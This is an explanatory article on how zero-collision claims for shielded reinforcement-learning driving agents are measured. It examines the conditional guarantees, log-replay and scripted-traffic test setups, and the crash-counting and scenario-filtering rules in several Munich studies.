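# How zero-collision claims for shielded driving agents are measured

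## What a shield promises and what a collision count shows

In research on self-driving cars, a shield is a component that checks each action proposed by a learned driving program (the agent) against a safety rule, and blocks, replaces or corrects any action that fails. It sits between the agent and the car the agent controls (the ego vehicle). Researchers build shields because a learned agent may drive well on average but offer no assurance about any single decision. Many of their papers compare the agent with and without the shield in simulation, and report that the shielded agent had no collisions.

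*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) reported ten collisions without a shield and none with it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The zero records what happened in those scenarios and does not prove that the shielded car cannot crash. The paper also contains a proof, but it supports a different, conditional statement.

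### From proposed action to executed action

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The designers tie this reward to the task, for example by adding points for progress along the road and deducting many for a crash. Over many episodes the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. The deduction makes crashes rarer but does not rule them out. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note that even an agent acting on everything it has learned may choose an unsafe action.

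Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted an existing idea for guarding control software to learning agents. They compute the shield in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a coarse model, or abstraction, of how the environment can behave. They treat driving as a game against the environment, in which an action is safe only if the agent can still avoid a violation from then on, whatever the environment does. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, because after some point braking no longer helps. The shield should also interfere as little as possible, so it forbids only actions from which the environment could force a violation.

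A driving shield typically takes in the current state (positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and the cars around it), a map of the road and a proposed action. It outputs an action that has passed a safety check. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods with hard guarantees, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write this check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the shield can verify action $a$ in state $s$ as safe and 0 otherwise. The function can reject an action that would have turned out fine, but it must never pass an unsafe one.

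The survey sorts 47 published works into three groups by how they deal with actions that fail:

- Masking removes the failing actions before the agent chooses, so that it can pick only from the safe ones.
- Replacement lets the agent choose freely and then swaps a failing action for a safe one, which may be a random safe action or a prepared emergency manoeuvre.
- Projection also steps in after the choice, but looks for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

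Masking suits an agent that chooses from a few options, such as "keep lane" and "change left", because the mask only has to mark each option as allowed or not. Replacement needs only one safe action to fall back on, but that action may be far from the one the agent chose and may stop it from finishing its task. Kochdumper and colleagues chose projection for that reason. Projection requires the shield to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and Krasowski and colleagues found that small rounding errors could leave the problem without a solution, so the shield still needed a fallback.

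### Predicting everything the other cars could do

Whether an action is safe depends on the other drivers, whose intentions the agent does not know. Many motion planners predict each car's most likely path and avoid it. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, instead use set-based prediction, which computes every position another vehicle could reach within stated physical limits and traffic rules. They assume that no vehicle accelerates or brakes beyond a fixed maximum, drives backwards in its lane, keeps accelerating above a set speed, or moves into a lane with oncoming traffic. In their tests, the maximum acceleration was 8 m/s² for vehicles and 0.6 m/s² for pedestrians. When a vehicle violates an assumption, the software drops that assumption for that vehicle and enlarges its predicted region.

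The ego vehicle gets a region as well, wide enough to cover sensor noise and imperfect steering. A planned motion passes if the two regions never overlap up to the end of the prediction, at time $t_h$:

$$O_{\text{ego}}(t) \cap O_{\text{others}}(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t \in [0, t_h].$$

The regions grow quickly. Far enough ahead, the other cars could be almost anywhere on the road, so no plan would pass. Pek and colleagues therefore verify only the first stretch of the intended path, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre, which is prepared in advance and brings the car to a safe state, usually by braking. While the car drives the verified stretch, the software looks for another stretch with its own fail-safe manoeuvre. If it finds one, the car carries on. Otherwise, the car executes the manoeuvre it already has, which is still valid because the earlier prediction allowed for whatever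 the other cars have done since.

Safety thus carries over from one step to the next by induction, which requires a safe starting state. According to the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, a safe sequence of actions exists if the system starts in a state that the shield can verify as safe. If the shield is switched on when the car is two metres behind a truck at motorway speed, it may have no safe action to choose.

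### The conditions on the guarantee

A shield guarantees, roughly, that the agent causes no collision if the other vehicles stay within the assumed limits, the sensors are right to within a stated error, and the ego vehicle moves as its model predicts.

The word "causes" matters because a car can't always avoid being hit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane highway. Nothing the car does can ensure that none of them will hit it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the parking lot. Researchers therefore pursue a weaker goal, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as the others obey traffic rules.

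Two cars in one lane are enough to show the conditions at work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive the smallest safe gap between a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right\}$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time and $a_{\text{accel}}$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least $a_{\text{rear}}$, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $a_{\text{front}}$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

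In this example, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to react, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The front car is assumed never to brake harder than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it reacts, then travels another 36.75 m while braking, for a total of 47 m. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe gap is 22 m. Under these assumptions, a shield that enforces this gap is proven to prevent the rear car from hitting the front car. The table shows what happens to the rear car if it is exactly 22 m behind when the front car starts to brake; in the fourth case, 22 m is the measured gap.

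| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² | Rear car stops with 8.3 m to spare |
| Front car brakes at 8 m/s², the assumed limit | Rear car stops with nothing to spare |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | Rear car hits it at about 28 km/h |
| Front car brakes at 8 m/s², but the sensor reads 22 m when the gap is 18 m | Rear car hits it at about 25 km/h |
| Front car brakes at 8 m/s², but on a wet road the rear car manages only 4 m/s² | Rear car hits it at about 44 km/h |

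In each of the last three rows, the formula is still correct and the shield has worked as designed, but a different condition has failed.

A shield can guard against worse behaviour by assuming it, but the car must then keep a larger gap. If the shield assumes the front car can brake at up to 10 m/s², the gap grows to 27 m. With no limit on the front car's braking, the gap is 47 m, which treats every car ahead as if it stood still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to set the values. Any shield that lets the car make progress in traffic has to exclude some physically possible behaviour from its assumptions.

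Alshiekh and colleagues build the condition into the mathematics. Their shield has to work only where the abstraction holds, so it counts as winning the game if the environment does something the abstraction excludes. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". A shield can keep the agent out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but it cannot ensure that a vision system has recognised the object in the road. Newer designs also give conditional guarantees. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses a language model to drive, guarantees collision-free driving for all behaviour of other road users that fits its traffic rules and modelling assumptions. The version of *RECREG* (2026) that learns its own model of the environment gives guarantees only if that model is correctly calibrated.

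Probabilistic shields give an even weaker guarantee, but they are useful where ruling out every accident is impossible. Such a shield allows an action if the agent could still keep the risk of disaster over a set number of steps at or below a threshold. The threshold applies to each decision separately. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the agent chooses at each of four steps between a harmless action and one with a 10 percent chance of disaster. A shield with a 10 percent threshold allows the risky action every time, because the agent could choose the harmless one at every later step. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a total risk of about 34 percent.

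### What a count of zero adds

A collision count is an unconditional observation that an agent had no collisions in $n$ episodes of one simulator. Anyone can make this observation of any agent, with or without a proof, but it covers only the situations the simulator happened to contain.

If the simulated traffic keeps to every limit the shield assumes, the proof already implies zero collisions, and the test can reveal only mistakes in implementing the proof in software. Krasowski and colleagues ran a test like this on a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft. They computed the safe states for disturbances within a fixed range and drew the simulated disturbances from a fixed range too. They found no violations in any shielded run, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each, and describe this result as expected. It was still worth checking, because rounding errors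 are easy to introduce, but it is no evidence about gusts stronger than the range allows. A shielded "self-driving car" tested by Alshiekh and colleagues also never crashed, but its world was even simpler. It drove around a block on a map of 480 by 480 pixels, with no other traffic and only walls to hit.

A collision count is more informative when the traffic can break the shield's assumptions, provided that it does so as real drivers do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish this realism once and for all. A simulator might predict one driving policy's accident rate almost perfectly. If the policy is then changed so that once in a hundred million times it does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash, the simulator may well not model that confusion, and its accuracy on the old policy would not reveal the omission. Adding a shield also changes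 the policy. If the shielded car brakes abruptly where the unshielded one would have rolled on, the result depends on how the driver behind reacts, which the simulator may never have had to predict accurately.

So a count of zero collisions means little until we know how the experimenters set up the test. Five of their choices matter most, and any one of them could hide the crash shown in the table, where the front car brakes at 10 m/s².

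- The traffic model decides how the other cars move. If their braking has a cap of 8 m/s², this crash cannot happen. In log replay, where cars follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, they brake only as hard as they did on the day of the recording.
- The source of the scenarios decides which situations come up. Recordings of free-flowing traffic will contain few emergency stops, while someone writing scenarios by hand can put one in each.
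- The counting rule decides which crashes enter the total. If it leaves out those for which the ego vehicle is not to blame, this one might go down as the front car's fault, because the front car broke the assumed limit.
- Episode length matters because the impact comes about 2.7 seconds after the front car starts to brake. An episode that ends sooner goes into the results as collision-free.
- The number of trials decides whether a rare event turns up at all. If one episode in 10,000 contains such a stop, a run of 2,000 will probably contain none.

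## Replaying recorded traffic and deciding which crashes count

Log replay is one way to surround a simulated car, called the ego vehicle, with realistic traffic by playing back recordings of real traffic. Two of the zero-collision results for shielded agents come from log-replay tests, one on motorways and one at city junctions, both by researchers at the Technical University of Munich. In both studies, the researchers counted only crashes that the ego vehicle caused. Replayed cars cannot react to the ego vehicle and sometimes drive into it, and the researchers excluded those crashes.

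### From a drone recording to a driving task

The motorway traffic comes from a public dataset, highD. To make it, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (*The highD Dataset*, 2018) hovered a drone beside motorways around Cologne and filmed a stretch of about 420 m from above. Drivers hardly notice the drone, and no vehicle hides another from its view. Software then found the vehicles in each frame, linked the detections into paths and smoothed them, which reduced the position error to about one pixel, or 10 cm. The sixty recordings, made at six sites, cover 16.5 hours and 110,000 vehicles. The median vehicle was in view for 13.6 seconds. The team filmed only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m.

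The experimenters turn a piece of recording into a test scenario by replacing one recorded vehicle with the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle starts at that vehicle's initial position and speed, and its goal is the patch of road where the replaced vehicle ended up. At every time step (0.04 s in highD), the simulator moves all the other vehicles to their next recorded positions, while the agent and the shield control the ego vehicle. The episode ends when the ego vehicle reaches the goal, the ego vehicle collides with something, or the recording ends.

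This is a closed-loop test because the agent's actions change the state it faces next, but they change only the ego vehicle's part of that state. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the driving benchmark nuPlan, notes that such a simulation quickly diverges once the planner acts differently from the recorded driver.

### Followers that cannot brake and gaps that nobody contests

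Suppose the driver the agent replaced was travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with another car 25 m behind. If the agent drives at 28 m/s instead, the gap shrinks by 2 m every second and closes after 12.5 seconds. A human driver would have slowed down long before then, but the replayed car keeps to its recorded path and hits the agent's car. Log replay therefore adds crashes, and it adds more when the agent drives more slowly or the scenario lasts longer. *SimNet* (2021) lists 60 rear collisions for one unshielded planner under log replay and 2 with simulated traffic that reacted.

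Log replay also makes the task easier. The deleted driver got from the start to the goal without a crash, so every scenario has at least one collision-free solution, and the other drivers have already left room for it. If the deleted driver changed lanes, the car behind in the new lane still leaves the recorded gap and doesn't speed up to close it, even if the ego vehicle never signals or arrives late. Merging into dense traffic then only requires steering into a moving gap that is already there, whereas on a real road it depends on whether another driver lets you in.

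A shielded agent cannot always use that hole, though. When Krasowski and her co-workers compared their motorway agents with the original human drivers, they found that the humans had violated the safe distance the shield enforces. The recorded path therefore proves that a car can get through without crashing, but not that it can do so while following the shield's rules.

These two biases do not cancel out, because they affect different crashes. Followers that cannot brake add impacts at the rear of the ego vehicle, while uncontested gaps remove impacts at its front and sides, which are the ones a shield mostly works to prevent.

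### Motorway driving on highD

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) used 5.1 hours of highD traffic on two-lane and three-lane roads, in scenarios that lasted about 12.5 seconds. The agent could move one lane left, move one lane right or stay in its lane, and the shield masked every option that failed its check.

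For this check, the shield planned a path of up to 2.7 seconds for each option, added full braking at the end, and used set-based prediction to test whether the ego vehicle could collide with another vehicle anywhere along it. If no option passed, a cruise controller with its own safety proof took over as the fail-safe manoeuvre. The shield assumed that vehicles brake at no more than 11.5 m/s², a little more than the acceleration of gravity. Drivers in ordinary daytime traffic are unlikely to brake harder than that, so these scenarios hardly test the assumption.

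The team trained agents with two kinds of neural network, a plain feed-forward network and an LSTM, which carries over information from earlier time steps. They kept a random 20 percent of the data for testing.

| Agent | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without shield | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Feed-forward without shield | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| LSTM with shield | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Feed-forward with shield | 0.0% | 75.4% |

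Krasowski and colleagues excluded scenarios with collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as another vehicle rear-ending it. They do not report how many scenarios they excluded or how many the test set contained. The zeros in the collision column therefore mean that the shielded agents caused no collisions in the remaining scenarios, which matches the abstract's wording that the agents "do not cause collisions".

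A further experiment shows that the scenarios offered plenty of chances to crash. The team removed the shield from agents that had trained with it and tested them again. The LSTM agent then collided in 23 percent of the test scenarios and the feed-forward agent in 27 percent, compared with about 1 percent for agents that had never had a shield. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the shielded agents had met no dangerous situations in training, so they had never learned to get out of one. The zero-collision result therefore applies only to the agent and shield together, and if the shield fails, an agent trained this way is much worse than an ordinary one.

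The team also added the shield to agents that had trained without it. These agents caused no collisions either, and they reached the goal in 87 percent of the scenarios. So the shield itself lowered the goal-reaching rate by about 8 to 10 percentage points, and the rest of the feed-forward agent's drop came from training with the shield on.

Those lost points matter more than they may seem, because most of the tasks were easy. The original drivers changed lanes in only about one in ten scenarios, possibly because traffic was light, so in most episodes an agent could reach its goal by staying in its lane and keeping up with traffic. Krasowski and colleagues report that the shielded agents drove more cautiously than normal drivers, especially in dense traffic, where the predicted regions of the other cars left little free road. An agent that falls too far behind cannot reach the goal before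 the recording ends.

### City junctions on inD

Junctions are harder for a shield than highways because other vehicles cross the ego vehicle's path. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, tested a new shield on inD, the urban counterpart of highD. *The inD Dataset* (Bock, Krajewski and colleagues, 2019) describes 10 hours of traffic with more than 11,500 road users, recorded by drone at four junctions in Aachen that have no traffic lights and a 50 km/h speed limit.

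The junction study made five exclusions:

- **One junction.** The team dropped the T-junction at Neuköllner Strasse, where a priority road with two lanes in each direction carries traffic to and from a motorway. The shield ignored traffic signs and lights, and with the shield on, the agent mostly stopped there and could not reach its goal.
- **Pedestrians and cyclists.** These are more than 5,000 of the 11,500 road users. One of the remaining junctions, Frankenburg, has a zebra crossing beside it. The replayed cars presumably still stop there, now for nobody.
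- **Unsafe starting states.** If the shield could not verify the deleted vehicle's starting state as safe, the team discarded the scenario.
- **Vehicles that appeared close by in the first planning cycle.** The first safety check could not allow for a car that was not yet in the recording, so the team discarded scenarios in which one turned up near the ego vehicle during the first 0.4 seconds.
- **Crashes not blamed on the ego vehicle.** The collision rate leaves these out, and the example given is again a vehicle that drives into the ego vehicle from behind.

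Some reasons for the exclusions are better than others. The shield's proof assumes a safe start, so it is fair to start the test from one. A car that suddenly appears beside the ego vehicle is a recording error. But pedestrians, cyclists and the Neuköllner Strasse junction are real, and leaving them out limits the result to car traffic at three junctions. Excluding the Neuköllner Strasse junction is the most awkward choice, because the team dropped it after seeing the shielded agent stop there.

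That left 4,829 scenarios, with 1,966 at Bendplatz, 1,904 at Frankenburg and 959 at Heckstrasse. The team kept 30 percent, about 1,450, for testing. For each junction, they trained one agent with the shield and one without, and gave every agent the exact position and speed of every other vehicle.

| Junction | Collisions without shield | Goal reached without shield | Collisions with shield | Goal reached with shield |
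|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 4.1% | 65.9% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Frankenburg | 7.2% | 44.4% | 0.0% | 25.3% |
| Heckstrasse | 1.4% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 28.8% |

By these rates, the shielded agents completed roughly 400 of the 1,450 test drives. In the other 1,050, they caused no collisions but didn't reach their destination.

The shield's junction check largely explains this. The shield finds the conflict zone, the stretch of the ego vehicle's lane that another vehicle could also enter, and treats it as blocked from the earliest moment that vehicle could get there. The ego vehicle may enter only if it can be out again by then. The check has no right-of-way rules, so this applies even when the other driver has to give way. In a steady flow of cars, the ego vehicle waits, and under log replay no driver will ever let it through.

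The team also tested this junction check separately from a second check, which covers safe distances and lane changes. With only the lane check, agents reached the goal in 54.6 to 75.8 percent of tests and caused collisions in 1.9 to 4.6 percent. With only the junction check, they reached the goal in 30.4 to 51.7 percent and caused collisions in 2.4 to 4.9 percent. Agents caused no collisions only when both checks were used, but at every junction they then reached the goal less often than with either check alone. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this low success rate mainly to conservative parameters, and expect that adding urban traffic rules to the check would help.

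A collision rate of zero has to be read beside the goal-reaching rate, because a car that never left the start would presumably also score 0.0 percent under the same counting rule. If a replayed car ran into it, the ego vehicle would hardly be blamed. The shielded agents completed some 400 drives, but their zero is evidence about crossing a junction only where the car crossed one. The zero is based on much more driving on the motorway, where the shielded agents completed at least three quarters of their drives.

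### Whose fault a replayed crash is

There is a good case for leaving out crashes like the one in which the follower was 25 m behind. The shield's guarantee assumes that other vehicles obey the traffic rules, including the rule to keep a safe distance from the car in front. A replayed follower breaks that rule because it is a recording and cannot react to the agent, so its failure to brake is not evidence of how human drivers behave. Counting such crashes would also penalise any agent that drives more slowly than the person it replaced, even when slowing down is sensible.

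Evidence from unshielded planners supports this. *AETHER* (2026), which describes a testbed for driving software, analyzes 200 log-replay collisions with vehicles in which the ego vehicle was not at fault. Of these, 98 percent were rear-end collisions. The ego vehicle had braked abruptly (harder than 4 m/s²) in the preceding two seconds in only 6 percent.

It would be risky to carry that 6 percent over to shielded agents. Hard braking is what many shields do when nothing else passes the check. In the junction study, one of the two fail-safe manoeuvres is to brake at the maximum rate, 8 m/s², until the car stands still. (The other is to accelerate out of the junction and then brake.)

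The exclusion can hide crashes that gentler braking by the ego vehicle would have prevented, as an invented example shows. Two cars travel at 14 m/s (50 km/h), 14 m apart. The ego vehicle is in front, and its shield triggers a fail-safe manoeuvre that brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The ego vehicle stops in 12.25 m. The follower needs 30.3 m to stop but has only 26.25 m, so it hits the ego vehicle at about 25 km/h. If the ego vehicle had braked at 4 m/s², the same driver would have stopped with about 8 m to spare.

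In real traffic, whether the car behind hits the ego vehicle depends on how hard the shield brakes. Log replay cannot show this, because a recorded follower that drove on at a steady speed will hit the ego vehicle whether the braking is gentle or hard. The counting rule then excludes both crashes, so a shield that brakes violently for no good reason and gets hit from behind scores zero collisions, the same as one that brakes gently.

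German traffic law forbids drivers to brake abruptly without reason, and *SanDRA*, in which a language model drives the vehicle, includes this ban among its formal traffic rules. But it defines a valid reason as the ego vehicle executing a fail-safe action, so a fail-safe manoeuvre can never break the rule, even if the shield braked only because its prediction was too cautious.

### One set of drives, three collision rates

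Imagine 1,000 replay scenarios, each driven once by an agent without a shield and once by the same agent with one. All the numbers here are invented. In 150 of the scenarios, the starting state is unsafe or another vehicle appears too close in the first planning cycle. The drives produce these crashes:

| What happened | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind after driving more slowly than the deleted driver | 22 | 40 |
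| Hit from behind after braking hard | 3 | 12 |
| Ran into another vehicle, in one of the 150 scenarios | 8 | 8 |
| Ran into another vehicle, in one of the other 850 | 14 | 0 |
| All crashes | 47 | 60 |

The shielded agent is more cautious, so replayed followers hit it more often. An experimenter could report any of three collision rates:

| Counting rule | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
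| All crashes, 1,000 scenarios | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| At-fault crashes, 1,000 scenarios | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| At-fault crashes after filtering, 850 scenarios | 1.6% | 0.0% |

The shield looks harmful if every crash is counted and perfect under the strictest filter. The junction study used a filter that counted only at-fault crashes.

A buyer of the car would want to know its crash rate among real drivers, which none of the three rates measures. Suppose that real drivers would have avoided all 40 crashes in which the ego vehicle only fell back, but just half of the 12 that followed hard braking. In the 850 ordinary scenarios, the shield would then have prevented 14 crashes at the front of the car and added up to six at the back. That is still an improvement, since the unshielded agent also has a few rear crashes, but the shielded agent would not be collision-free.

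Readers can recompute the collision rate under a different rule only if the paper reports the number of scenarios before filtering, the number that each filter removed and the number tested. The paper must also report how every test episode ended: at the goal, out of time, off the road, in a crash that the ego vehicle caused or in one that it didn't. If episodes with excluded crashes are dropped altogether, the paper should report that too, because that changes the rate's denominator. For each excluded crash, readers need the point of impact, the ego vehicle's braking in the last few seconds and whether a fail-safe manoeuvre was under way. They also need all of this for the unshielded agent on the same scenarios.

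Both Krasowski studies report the final percentages and the rule for deciding which crashes count, which is more than some papers do, but neither reports how many crashes it left out. A reader therefore can't tell whether replayed cars hit the shielded agents in 1 percent of the episodes or in 20 percent.

### Whether later studies changed the rules

Members of the same group later published at least three more tests of shielded driving agents. One is the study by Kochdumper and colleagues. Two others, Wang's *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) and Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, use highD again, with 40-second scenarios.

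| Study | Crashes caused by others | Unsafe starting states | Goal reached with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues, highD | Excluded, number not given | No filter stated | 75.4 to 87.5% |
| Krasowski and colleagues, inD | Excluded, number not given | Removed, number not given | 25.3 to 29.9% |
| Wang, highD | No rule stated | No filter stated | 88.1 to 93.2% |
| Kochdumper and colleagues | No rule stated | No filter stated | 96.3% |
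| Wang and Althoff, highD | Reported separately for a trial with random actions | 464 of 2,816 scenarios removed | Shown as a training curve |

Wang changed the shield itself. It keeps a safe distance from the cars in front and behind when possible. Otherwise, it accepts less than the full safe distance from the car behind but still tries to prevent a collision with it. This addresses the weakness that the at-fault rule hides. On the highD test set, the agent collided in 3.07 percent of scenarios and reached the goal in 83.36 percent without the shield. With it, the agent had no collisions and reached the goal in 93.22 percent. If Wang counted every crash, this zero is a much stronger result than the one from 2020 because it covers collisions with replayed followers. Wang doesn't mention excluding any crashes, but doesn't confirm that all of them were counted.

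Wang also tried to reduce the agents' dependence on the shield. An agent trained with the shield but tested without it collided in 29.27 percent of the tests, in line with the earlier result. Wang then trained another agent with a penalty for each correction by the shield, proportional to the correction's size. Without the shield, that agent collided in 4.33 percent of the tests, close to the rate of the agent that had never used a shield.

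In the study by Kochdumper and colleagues, the shield reduced crashes from ten to none. It did not do this by making the agent stop more often, since the agent reached its goal in slightly more of the 2,000 scenarios with the shield (1,925) than without it (1,907). But there were only ten crashes to prevent, and the study gives no rule on fault for the driving experiment, so readers can't tell whether either crash count includes impacts from behind.

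Wang and Althoff come closest to a full account. Before training an agent, they ran the shield with random actions and reported how the 2,816 scenarios ended. In 16.48 percent, the shield could not find a safe plan for motion along the road from the starting state, and in another 1.13 percent it failed for sideways motion. The ego vehicle reached the goal in 23.79 percent and ran out of time in 47.09 percent. In the remaining 11.51 percent, about 324 scenarios, another vehicle caused a collision.

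These figures show the size of two of the exclusions. The filter for unsafe starts, which the team applied only to the 16.48 percent, removed about one scenario in six. Real drivers were travelling on a motorway in these positions, many of them perhaps just closer to the car in front than the shield allows. The shielded car caused no collisions, but it was still involved in a collision in more than a tenth of the scenarios.

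That share would probably be lower for a trained agent, which does not brake and accelerate at random, but higher than in the 2020 study because the scenarios last three times as long. The shield's design may also contribute, because its safe-distance calculation accounts for the vehicle behind in a lane that the ego vehicle might move into, but not for the vehicle behind in the ego vehicle's own lane.

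## Scripted traffic in SUMO and highway-env

In log replay, a car following the ego vehicle cannot brake for it. In scripted traffic, a fixed formula sets each simulated car's speed from the gaps and speeds around it, so the car behind slows down when the ego vehicle does. Experimenters can also choose the traffic density and generate any number of episodes without recording real traffic.

Many tests of learned driving agents use one of two free simulators. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), from the German Aerospace Center, simulates whole road networks. The Python package highway-env provides small ready-made reinforcement learning tasks, such as motorway driving and merging. The scripted drivers in both are built to avoid crashes because their formulas come from traffic-flow research, where a crash is usually a nuisance. In *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, Erdmann and Wagner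 (2025) describe SUMO's default driver, which they helped develop, and call its freedom from crashes a "show-stopper" for modeling traffic safety.

### How a scripted driver chooses a speed

The physicists Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in 2000. It gives a driver's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0+\max\left\{0,\; vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right\}$$

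Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The settings are the maximum acceleration $a$, a comfortable braking rate $b$, the desired time gap $T$, the gap between stationary cars $s_0$, and an exponent $\delta$, usually 4. On an empty road, the last term vanishes and the driver speeds up towards $v_0$. In traffic, the driver compares $s$ with the desired gap $s^*$ and brakes when $s$ is much too small.

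Suppose a scripted driver is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and would like to do 25 m/s. The ego vehicle cuts in 15 m ahead at 18 m/s. SUMO lists default values for a car of $a$ = 2.6 m/s², $b$ = 4.5 m/s², a minimum gap of 2.5 m and a time gap of 1 s. With these, the desired gap is 2.5 + 20 + 5.8 = 28.3 m, nearly twice the actual one, and the formula gives

$$\dot v = 2.6\,\left[1-0.41-3.57\right] \approx -7.8 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

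That is close to an emergency stop. A human driver closing the gap at only 2 m/s, with 7.5 seconds before contact, would probably just ease off the accelerator. IDM traffic therefore brakes harder for a cut-in than people might, so an agent that relies on other drivers to brake will look safer than it is.

SUMO's default driver follows a different rule, which Stefan Krauß and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. The driver picks the highest speed from which it could still stop if the car ahead braked to a standstill:

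$$\frac{v^2}{2b}+v\tau \;\le\; \frac{V^2}{2B}+g$$

The left side is the distance the follower needs, made up of its braking distance at rate $b$ and the distance it covers in the time gap $\tau$. The right side is the distance available, made up of the braking distance of the car ahead, which travels at speed $V$ and brakes at rate $B$, and the gap $g$ between them (less the 2.5 m that SUMO keeps in reserve). If both cars brake equally hard, the highest safe speed is

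$$v_{\text{safe}} = -b\tau+\sqrt{(b\tau)^2+V^2+2bg}.$$

In the cut-in example, $g$ is 12.5 m and $v_{\text{safe}}$ is 16.9 m/s. With SUMO's default time step of one second, the follower brakes at about 3.1 m/s², less than half the rate the IDM gives here. The current version of SUMO adds up braking distances step by step instead of using this smooth formula, which lowers the safe speed to 16.6 m/s. The Krauss model brakes less than the IDM because it only requires that the follower be able to stop, whereas the IDM tries to restore a comfortable distance.

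Erdmann and Wagner also give the full update rule. The driver takes the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, the vehicle's speed limit, and the speed it can reach by accelerating for one step. To imitate imperfect driving, SUMO then subtracts a random amount, which is at most 1.3 m/s per second with default settings. Because this randomness can only lower the speed, it never makes a default driver follow too closely.

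### How a scripted driver changes lanes

MOBIL, a lane-change rule that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, uses the accelerations from a model such as the IDM. The driver considering a change ($c$) works out three accelerations before and after the move: its own, that of the driver who would end up behind it in the new lane ($n$), and that of the driver now behind it in the old lane ($o$). A tilde marks the value after the change. The driver moves over only if both conditions hold:

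$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

$$\tilde a_c-a_c+p\left[(\tilde a_n-a_n)+(\tilde a_o-a_o)\right]>\Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The first condition is that the new follower must not have to brake harder than $b_{\text{safe}}$. The second is that the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus the two followers' gains and losses weighted by a politeness factor $p$, must exceed a threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$. This threshold stops drivers from switching lanes for no real benefit.

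The first condition limits the situations a shield can face in a test. In the example above, the ego vehicle's cut-in made an IDM driver brake at 7.8 m/s². A MOBIL driver with $b_{\text{safe}}$ set to 4 m/s² would never make that cut-in, so the scripted cars will not cut in on the ego vehicle that sharply.

In SUMO's own lane-change models, drivers change lanes to stay on their route, let others in, go faster, or obey the rule to keep right. By default, they respect safe gaps.

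### SUMO settings that change the collision count

An experimenter usually lets SUMO drive the other cars and sends commands for the ego vehicle from an outside program. By default, SUMO restricts how the vehicle carries out those commands. According to SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* page, the default "speed mode" is 31, which leaves all checks on. The vehicle may drive below the safe speed calculated by the car-following model, but not above it, and it must respect limits on acceleration and braking, right of way and red lights. If an agent commands 20 m/s when the safe speed is 16.9 m/s, its car drives at 16.9 m/s.

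SUMO's built-in safety checks act as a shield. If a researcher leaves them on, even a reckless agent rarely runs into the car in front. Comparing shielded and unshielded agents then understates the benefit of the shield being tested, and part of the shielded agent's collision-free record is due to SUMO. Setting the speed mode to 96 turns off every check. Setting it to 0, which the documentation labels as an older way to do this, turns off most of them.

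Lane changes have a similar setting. The default mode, 1621, carries out the agent's request "with full consideration for safety constraints", and nearby cars adjust their speed to help. If an agent asks to move into an occupied lane, SUMO will therefore either block the move or have other cars make room, whereas the same move on a real road might cause a collision. Researchers can also bypass these checks by setting the ego vehicle's position directly. According to SUMO's documentation, the command for moving a vehicle along its lane does no collision checks.

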